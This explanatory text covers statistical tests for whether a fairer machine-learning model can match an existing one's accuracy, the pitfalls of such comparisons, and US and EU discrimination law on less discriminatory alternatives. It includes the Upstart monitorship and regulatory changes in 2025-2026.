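The table shows how the two kinds of test can disagree. In each row, the models differ in correctness on 10% of cases and the margin is one point.

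| Test cases | Measured loss | Significant drop? | Upper limit for the loss | One-point loss ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | No | 1.6 points | No |
| 10,000 | 0 | No | 0.5 points | Yes |
| 50,000 | 0.5 points | Yes | 0.7 points | Yes |

In the last row, the drop is almost certainly real, but it is also almost certainly smaller than the organisation said it would accept.

The required number of cases is proportional to how often one model is right and the other wrong, and inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Halving the margin from one point to half a point raises the number from 6,200 to about 24,700. Testing both models on the same people requires far fewer people than testing them on separate samples. With separate samples and a one-point margin, the lender would need about 16,600 people for each model if both were 84% accurate.

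The per-group no-harm condition requires more test data because every group has to pass. If a group makes up 10% of applicants, the test set needs 62,000 cases to include 6,200 from that group. If each of two groups has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that both pass is only 64%, and raising that to 80% takes about 8,400 cases per group.

The claim that the model became fairer needs its own test. Suppose the lender has 500 test cases from each group, and the new model changes 10% of the decisions in each. The standard error of the change in the selection-rate gap is about 2 points, so a measured reduction of less than about 3.3 points could easily be due to chance.

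### A test for whether any improvement is possible

A non-inferiority test compares two finished models. An auditor may have only the model in use, and want to know whether a fairer one could do the job as well. Auerbach and colleagues developed a test for this situation. Its null hypothesis is that no such improvement is possible. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
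2. On one half, search for a candidate model that appears fairer than the current one without being less accurate for either group.
3. On the other half, test whether the candidate meets the requirements for group A's accuracy, group B's accuracy and the disparity.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and take the median of the p-values.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the median is below 0.025.

The split matters because a search can find a model that only fits chance patterns in the first half, and such a model has no advantage on the second half. The candidate has to meet all three requirements, so the evidence for an improvement is only as strong as the weakest of the three results. If the p-values were 0.001, 0.004 and 0.20, the split would give little evidence of an improvement, even if the gain in fairness were clear.

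The limit of 0.025 keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. If no improvement is possible, the p-value from any one split falls below 0.025 at most 2.5% of the time, so on average at most 2.5% of the splits have such a low p-value. The median p-value is that low only if at least half of the splits have one. This can happen at most 5% of the time, because if it happened more often, the average share would exceed 2.5%.

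Repeating the split and taking the median p-value also makes the result harder to manipulate, because one unusually low p-value has little effect on the median. An analyst who needed only one split could try 20 and report the best. If no improvement were possible and the splits were independent, at least one of the 20 would have a p-value below 5% about 64% of the time. Splits of the same data overlap, so the actual probability would be lower.

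The analyst's choice of tolerance determines what step 3 has to show. If each group may lose up to 1% of its accuracy, step 3 is in effect a non-inferiority test for each group. If the tolerance is zero, step 3 has to show that both groups gain, and a candidate exactly as accurate as the current model would almost always fail.

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to 48,784 patients in the data on the hospital algorithm that predicted cost. They found that a different algorithm could cut the disparity by 64% without losing accuracy if they defined accuracy by patients' health needs, but they could not establish that any improvement was possible if they defined it by cost.

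The cost result is weak evidence of a real conflict, because the researchers trained their candidates to predict health need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that models trained on health capture much less of total costs than models trained on cost, so these candidates were likely to fail. A search for models that predict cost might have found one that did so equally well with a smaller disparity.

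Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that an improvement exists, but not that any particular model achieves it, because each split produces its own candidate model. An organisation that wants to use such a model still has to train a final version and test it on people whose data was not used in the search.

### Estimating the frontier itself

Liu and Molinari avoid searching for a candidate by estimating the fairness-accuracy frontier, which Liang and colleagues defined from two groups' error rates. Each possible decision rule is a point on a chart, with group A's error rate on one axis and group B's on the other. The points form a convex region, because a lender can reach any point on the line between two rules by choosing between them at random.

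An analyst can trace the edge of such a region with straight lines. Each pair of weights, $w_A$ and $w_B$, sets the slope of a line, and the line touches the region at the rule with the lowest weighted error. There is no need to train a separate model for every pair of weights, because the best rule simply picks the better decision for each kind of applicant. The lowest weighted error is therefore

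$$E\Big[\min_{d\in\{0,1\}}\big(w_A\,\theta^A_d(X)+w_B\,\theta^B_d(X)\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta^g_d(x)$ is the expected loss that decision $d$ causes in group $g$ among people with features $x$, divided by the group's share of the population. Once the analyst has estimated these functions, varying the weights gives the whole edge. Mathematicians call this description of a region, apart from a change of sign, its support function.

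To test whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, Liu and Molinari compare this region with the set of all improvements on the current model. The ordinary lending model from the earlier example has error rates of 14% in group A and 18% in group B, so an improvement can't raise either rate or widen the 4-point gap. Rates of 13% and 16% would qualify, but 10% and 18% would not, because the gap would grow to 8 points. If the current model is on the frontier, a straight line can separate the possible improvements from the achievable results. This is impossible if the model is below the frontier, because the two sets overlap. The test rejects the hypothesis that the model is on the frontier when the estimated overlap is too large to attribute to chance.

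The same estimates can show whether excluding group identity would do harm. The analyst takes the rule that is best for group A and subtracts group B's error rate from group A's, then does the same for the rule that is best for group B. If the two differences have opposite signs, each group does better than the other under its own best rule, and excluding group identity makes every point on the frontier worse. In the earlier example of borrowers who often change address, the differences are −50 and +50 percentage points. The test checks whether sampling error could explain the opposite signs.

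Liu and Molinari also estimate how far the current model is from the fairest point on the frontier. The calculation depends on whether any rule gives both groups the same error rate, so they have to test that first.

These methods need large samples and good estimates of the expected losses. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* shows that sampling error and differences between the groups' distributions distort a frontier estimated from limited data. In the 2025 version of their paper, Liu and Molinari use a debiased estimator, which is less sensitive to mistakes in the machine-learning estimates it relies on. Even so, the test covers every rule that the features allow, so the alternative it shows to exist could be too complicated for a lender to use or could require random decisions.

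### When outcomes are missing

Lenders don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, which can make it impossible to measure a model's accuracy precisely. The ordinary lending model approves 410 people who repay and 70 who default, so 85% of its approvals are correct. It refuses the other 520 applicants. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 41%, if all of them would have repaid, to 93%, if all would have defaulted. A confidence interval based only on approved applicants doesn't account for this range.

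*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends the frontier tests to data where outcomes are known only for some people, such as approved loan applicants. One approach assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, those with known outcomes are no different from those without. The analyst can then give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones. This assumption would fail if loan officers acted on unrecorded information.

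The other approach assumes nothing about why outcomes are missing. It applies when accuracy is measured by the share of correct decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates between the two groups. The analyst checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current model on the frontier. If none would, the method constructs a single alternative model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

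Such an alternative exists if, for example, the lender has been approving a type of applicant who usually defaults, and this type makes up the same share of each group. Refusing these applicants raises accuracy in both groups and leaves the gap in selection rates unchanged. This holds whether or not the people the lender already refuses would have repaid.

### Confidence bands around trade-off curves

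Researchers often compare fairness methods by plotting the fairness gap each one achieves at every level of accuracy. These curves can mislead because they depend on the test sample. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) shows two curves for the same model on the COMPAS data, drawn from different test samples. Between accuracies of 62% and 66%, one curve looked clearly worse than the other.

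They therefore put a confidence band around the best achievable curve. To avoid training many models, they train one neural network that takes the weight on fairness as an extra input. They vary this weight during training, so the finished network can make predictions for any weight.

They then measure the network's accuracy and gap on a separate calibration set. Suppose they are 95% confident that both its accuracy is at least 80% and its gap is at most 7 points. The smallest gap that any network of this type can achieve at 80% accuracy must then be at most 7 points, because this network already achieves that. A method with 80% accuracy and a gap of 12 points probably has room for improvement.

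The lower edge of the band is less certain, because a better network than the one measured may exist. Taufiq and colleagues train two more models separately, and if either does better than the network, they lower the edge by the largest difference. They had to do this for 2 of the 12 curves they show.

The bands can be wide. One of the methods, which works for any sample size, gives a 95% interval for accuracy of about ±4.3 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases and ±1.4 with 10,000. The guarantee applies to each accuracy level separately, so if someone checks 40 levels, a couple may fall outside the band by chance.

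### The Wasserstein projection test

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) test fairness and utility together in *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs*. Their null hypothesis is that a decision rule has an expected utility of at least $r$ and a selection-rate gap, averaged over all possible cut-offs, of at most $\varepsilon$. Averaging over cut-offs stops a developer from passing the test by choosing a cut-off at which the groups' selection rates happen to match.

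The test uses a Wasserstein distance to measure how much the features of people in the sample would have to change for the rule to meet both standards. The distance depends on how many people's features have to change and by how much. If small changes to a few applicants' incomes would be enough, chance could explain why the rule falls short, but if many applicants' features would have to change a lot, the rule probably does fail to meet the standards.

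The test starts by assuming that the rule is acceptable, so it can provide evidence against a rule but can't prove that one is acceptable. It is also conservative about rejecting because its critical value comes from an upper bound. That may suit an auditor who wants strong grounds before making an accusation. But a developer who cites a failure to reject as proof of fairness makes the same mistake as treating "no significant drop" as "no drop". The test also assumes that $r$ is known exactly, so setting it to the old model's measured accuracy ignores the uncertainty in that measurement.

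### Weak baselines and reused test data

Comparing a new method with a poor baseline reveals little about the method, even if the comparison is statistically sound. Taufiq and colleagues used their bands to check how often existing methods gave worse results than were achievable on census records, criminal records, photographs and online comments. Adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict people's group from the model's outputs, gave worse results than were achievable 45% of the time, compared with 35% for a post-processing method, 21% for the widely used reductions method and only 3% for a method based on kernel density estimates. A researcher could easily make a new method look like an advance by comparing it only with adversarial training.

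Unequal tuning is a warning sign. If researchers tried 200 settings for their own method and one for the baseline, some of the reported gain may come from the extra tuning and would shrink if someone tuned the baseline as carefully.

Choosing a model by its results on the test data can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a lender trains 100 models, all with a true selection-rate gap of 10 points, and measures each gap on 500 people per group. If about half of applicants get a loan, the standard error of each measurement is about 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would be about 2 points on average. A lender who chose that model would appear to have removed four fifths of the gap, but the gap measured on new people would average about 10 points. Testing all the models on the same people makes their measurement errors similar, which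 reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

### Small groups

Measured gaps tend to be too large when groups are small, because the measured rates differ by chance even if the true rates are equal. Suppose a model finds 80% of ill patients in each of two groups, but the test set contains 3,000 ill patients from one group and only 30 from the other. The measured true positive rates will differ by about 6 points on average. If a model's true accuracy is 85% in each of five groups, and each group has 100 people in the test set, the highest and lowest measured accuracies will typically be about 8 points apart.

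A team can report a large gap between groups one year and a small one the next without having changed anything, because rates based on few cases vary by chance. The usual sign is a gap that varies widely between test samples or from year to year. Reporting the number of cases behind each group's rate, with a confidence interval, shows how uncertain the rate is. Pooling several years of data can reduce this uncertainty if the population has been stable.

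### Choosing the fairness measure after seeing the results

A developer with four fairness measures, three ways of defining the groups and two cut-offs can make 24 comparisons. If a method has no effect and the comparisons are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement at the 5% level. Real comparisons overlap, so the chance is lower, but a developer who reports only the best one can still mislead people, even if every number is accurate.

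Even when every number is precise, the choice of measure can change the conclusion, as it did for the random forests that Samad and colleagues trained on mortgage data. Switching from differences to ratios can have a similar effect. Selection rates of 1% and 2% differ by only one percentage point, but members of one group are twice as likely to be selected.

A common sign of selective reporting is that a paper uses one measure on one dataset and a different measure on the next without explaining why. The best protection is to name the main measure before the test and publish the results for the others as well. A developer who wants to claim success on any of 24 measures can divide the 5% significance threshold by 24, which gives a stricter threshold of about 0.2% for each.

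### New populations

A confidence interval applies only to people like those in the test sample. Suppose a hospital's model gives ill patients an average score of 0.7 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. Cut-offs of 0.5 for group A and 0.4 for group B give both groups a true positive rate of 84%. At a second hospital, group B's records are less complete, and its ill patients score 0.1 lower on average. The same cut-offs now give group B a true positive rate of only 69%, 15 points below group A's.

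Some fairness gains have held up in new data. Changing what the hospital algorithm predicts reduced the disparity both at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied and among the manufacturer's own patients. The separate cut-offs that Rodolfa and colleagues tested kept working on later cohorts. Other changes have helped in some places but not in others. For example, adding Census data to property tax models made no clear difference in most of the counties that Smith and colleagues studied.

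All three studies, though, refitted the model or reset the cut-offs using data from the new place or period. They are evidence that a method can work in a new setting, but much weaker evidence on whether a finished model stays fair when an organisation moves it unchanged. Gaps can shift even within one prison system, as Singh and Castillo found in Catalonia when they compared the training data with later releases.

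A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere can run it on its own patients without acting on the results, then compare the groups once the outcomes are known. Few hospitals will have 6,200 suitable patients in every group. If a group has 500 patients, and only one of the two models is correct for 10% of them, the hospital has an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of about 3.5 points when there is no loss. It should then report that figure as the loss it could rule out, rather than report that it found no loss.

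## What discrimination law requires when a fairer model works equally well

In the United States, a company that uses a model with worse results for a protected group can be liable for discrimination if a fairer model would have served its business equally well. This rule still applies to hiring and housing. Whether it applies to lending outside housing is disputed, because the federal regulator of consumer lending rejected it in 2026.

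### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about employment. Black and colleagues describe the three steps that such cases now follow:

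1. The plaintiff shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, which lawyers call business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same need with a smaller disparity. This is the less discriminatory alternative.

For the first step, analysts often divide the disadvantaged group's selection rate by the other group's. Under a federal rule of thumb for employment, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign. The ordinary lending model from the earlier example approves 34% of group B and 62% of group A, a ratio of 55%. The lender could answer that its model predicts who will repay, which would probably satisfy the second step.

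The third step then depends on whether a fairer model could work as well. The retrained model in the same example approves 38% of group B and is two points more accurate, so the plaintiff would have a strong case. Its ratio is still only 61%, but an alternative just has to be less discriminatory than the current practice.

### Who has to look for the alternative

A rejected applicant rarely has the company's data or the skills to build a competing model, while the company can easily check for disparities as it builds its own. Black and colleagues therefore argue that a company should have to make a reasonable search for fairer models before it uses one with a disparity. They also argue that a company can't call its model "necessary" if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate but fairer one.

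Their proposal has some precedent. Soon after the 1971 decision, a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the plaintiff's task, and in June 1989 it made that task harder. Congress responded in 1991 by restoring the law on alternatives as it stood the day before the 1989 decision. But that earlier law was also unclear, and Black and colleagues argue that this leaves courts free to consider the company's search at the second step.

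Under their proposal, a company would have to:

- collect or estimate data on people's groups
- measure disparities before and after it starts using a model
- search for alternatives and record why it stopped
- have a procedure for adopting what it finds

The company would have to pay for any improvement that reduces the disparity and recovers its own cost, such as an extra feature that makes the model sufficiently more accurate. A larger disparity would justify more spending. If the company's search missed a good alternative, the plaintiff could still present it at the third step.

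One objection is that a company can't prove no alternative exists. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave a similar reason in 2013 for placing the burden of proof on plaintiffs in housing cases. A duty to make a reasonable search largely avoids this problem, because the company only has to show what it tried. A more serious worry is that a company could search diligently and then reject every fairer model as slightly too inaccurate.

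### How close "equally effective" has to be

Courts and agencies have never agreed on how well an alternative has to perform. Some courts have required it to be "equally effective", while federal lending examiners have used "approximately equally effective". HUD rejected "equally effective" for housing because many housing practices are hard to quantify.

There is some support for making companies accept a small loss. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, took action against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota for letting car dealers add a markup to borrowers' interest rates. It named three alternative policies, each of which would have cost the lenders some interest revenue. But courts have rejected alternatives with high costs, especially when it was unclear that the alternatives would reduce the disparity.

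Black and colleagues set this dispute aside by assuming the strictest standard, equal accuracy, and argue that a fairer model almost always exists even then. But Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax, reports in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) that fairer models often score worse on a company's chosen measure, because developers have optimised the existing model for that measure. A standard that allows no loss could therefore exclude most of the alternatives a search finds.

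### Whether choosing a model by its effect on groups is itself discrimination

To find a fairer model, a company has to look at how each candidate model affects different groups. Some lawyers see this as disparate treatment, particularly since the Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action in college admissions in 2023.

Black and colleagues reply that the court objected to universities using race to decide on individual applicants. A developer who compares models by their overall effects doesn't decide on anyone because of their race, and then uses the same model for every applicant. They add that the constitutional clause behind the ruling doesn't apply directly to private companies. This second argument is weaker, because the court applied the same standard to Harvard, a private university that takes federal money.

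Black and colleagues accept that some fairness methods, such as training a model to equalise selection rates, may raise legal concerns. Setting a separate cut-off for each race is riskier, because two applicants with the same score can then get different decisions. But it is hard to separate choosing a model from training one, because a developer who trains 1,000 models and keeps the one with the smallest racial gap is also optimising for a smaller gap, though more slowly and less directly than by training with a fairness objective.

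Courts may soon have to address this objection. In a lawsuit described in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the industry group argues that the state's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

### Judging an alternative by its projected performance

A plaintiff who builds an alternative model after the applications have arrived has an unfair advantage. Laufer and colleagues show this with a deliberately absurd rule. Suppose a lender built its model on 10,000 past loans and has since received 5,000 applications. The plaintiff proposes a rule that approves only the past borrowers who repaid, plus all 5,000 new applicants. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old loans and approves every group of new applicants at the same rate. A plaintiff can construct such a rule whenever no two applicants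 have identical data.

No court would accept it, but an ordinary model that has memorised its training cases has the same fault to a lesser degree. Testing the model on held-back data would normally reveal the memorisation, but by the time of a trial the plaintiff may have seen all the available data.

Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that, on new people, is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller selection-rate gap. If both models are of the same type, a court can usually compare their measured results. If a lender used a simple model because it had little data, and a plaintiff offers a complicated neural network, the court should be more sceptical of the network's better results.

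It also matters which data a court uses to compare the models. Suppose two models look equally good before release and the lender picks one arbitrarily, but later applications show that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think a court should judge the lender's past conduct on the data available before release, since the lender could not have known about the difference. They think the court should use all the data, including the later applications, to decide which model the lender should use from now on. They leave open how a single legal standard could serve both purposes. A court might do so by ordering the lender to change models without penalising it for the earlier choice.

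### What the Upstart monitor found

The Upstart case is the most detailed public account of a search for a fairer model at a real lender. It began after the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns in 2020 about Upstart's use of borrowers' education data. The parties asked Relman Colfax to look for less discriminatory practices that "maintain the Model's predictiveness" in the agreement that set up the monitorship (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). They did not say how much predictiveness an alternative could lose.

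*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes how the monitor, Relman Colfax, searched for fairer alternatives to the model. It searched because Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of White applicants', its threshold for looking for alternatives. The monitor tried many combinations of the model's existing variables and adjusted the training settings. Most of the resulting models were either too inaccurate or no fairer, and the monitor focused on two.

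Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error metric that covers both defaults and early repayment, since either can reduce a lender's income. The table compares the two alternatives with Upstart's model at the time. The last three rows are estimates.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error metric | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
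| Their annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both models narrowed the gap in approvals for Black and Hispanic applicants. Model 4 narrowed it more, bringing every group's ratio to at least 90%. Upstart would have earned more from either model because it collects a fee on each loan, but the banks and investors that fund the loans would have earned less.

The profit estimates treat the existing model's predictions as correct, so they count any departure from them as an error. But all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 overpredicted the least, so the real losses could be smaller than those in the table. The public version of the report omits the error metric's starting value, so outsiders can't calculate the relative size of a 4.8-point rise.

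The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 if Upstart had not already updated its own model, but it would not have recommended Model 4. Black and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the monitor found multiple viable alternatives. The monitor never checked whether Model 2 predicted risk less accurately for some groups than for others, although its own criteria called for this check.

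### Why Upstart and its monitor disagreed

The monitor based its tolerance on how much the existing model's error varied between samples of borrowers. The average error had a standard error of 10 points, so the monitor would accept an alternative whose average error was up to 10 points higher. It reasoned that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty when it deployed the model. Model 2 was within the limit, but Model 4 exceeded it.

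Upstart instead measured the difference between two models on the same borrowers, which can reveal a consistent difference even when it is small compared with the variation between samples. For example, if the existing model's error were 480, 500 and 520 points on three samples and an alternative's were 485, 505 and 525, the alternative would be worse by 5 points every time.

Upstart had the better argument on this statistical point. The monitor's tolerance also depended on the number of test samples. The monitor had used five, but Upstart normally used at least 15, and with 15 the tolerance would have been about 5 points instead of 10. Model 2 would still have narrowly passed.

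But a consistent difference can still be too small to matter, which was the monitor's stronger argument. Model 2 predicted defaults alone as well as the existing model did. In a separate experiment with simplified models, the monitor trained a baseline and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This evidence is modest because the test covered a single quarter and the monitor had used later data, including data from that quarter, to choose the alternative's variables.

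Upstart usually updated its model only if the error fell by at least 1 point, because smaller gains didn't justify the cost. This suggests that a loss of less than 1 point would have been hard to call commercially important, but Model 2's loss was almost 5 points. Some other lenders accept a fall of up to 5% in their chosen accuracy measure. Upstart argued that it couldn't do the same because its business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible.

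Relman Colfax knew of no court decision on a comparable case and acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. The law is therefore unsettled on whether lenders must accept a 3.6% fall in profit.

Upstart did adopt the 90% threshold. It also developed its own search method, which it said could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Upstart also proposed offering disadvantaged borrowers lower rates based on where they lived. It would have used a special purpose credit programme, a legal exception that lets lenders target underserved groups. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on the proposal.

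### US law in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a statute, so this one's effect varies by area of law.

**Lending.** The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognised disparate impact since 1977. The CFPB removed the disparate-impact provisions with a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Under the new text, the act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims, a position the agency in charge had never taken, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes like the one Upstart proposed.

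Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), written by lawyers who support the change, says it brings enforcement back to the words of the statute. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer advocacy group NCLC, says the rule contradicts 50 years of decisions by Congress, courts and regulators. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether they will agree with this one. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued on October 29 to overturn the rule. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports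 that this was the second such suit. No ruling has been reported yet.

The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages as well as sales and rentals. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and no agency can reverse that decision. A mortgage lender can therefore still face a private suit for not adopting a less discriminatory alternative, even though the CFPB has rejected disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

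Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into employment law in 1991, so only Congress can remove it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission stopped pursuing disparate-impact complaints in 2025, but workers and job applicants can still sue.

Protection is weakest under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal funds. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules for the organisations it funds. Private plaintiffs can't bring these claims instead, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that they have no right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

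States can enforce their own discrimination rules whatever federal agencies do. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending and employment. Massachusetts has already acted against a student lender that allegedly failed to test its AI models for disparate impact. According to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*, the models allegedly used the default rates of applicants' colleges, which led to worse results for some racial groups. The state and the lender settled, so no court decided how good an alternative model would have had to be.

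### The European Union

European Union law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. It covers employment and, for race and sex, access to goods and services, including loans. A neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving that aim. If a fairer model would work as well, a company will struggle to show that its existing one is necessary.

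The burden of proof in EU law is closer to what Black and colleagues propose for the United States. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to justify its practice. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires checks for bias in the data behind high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring. It lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity for these checks under strict conditions, which makes it easier to find out whether a fairer model exists.
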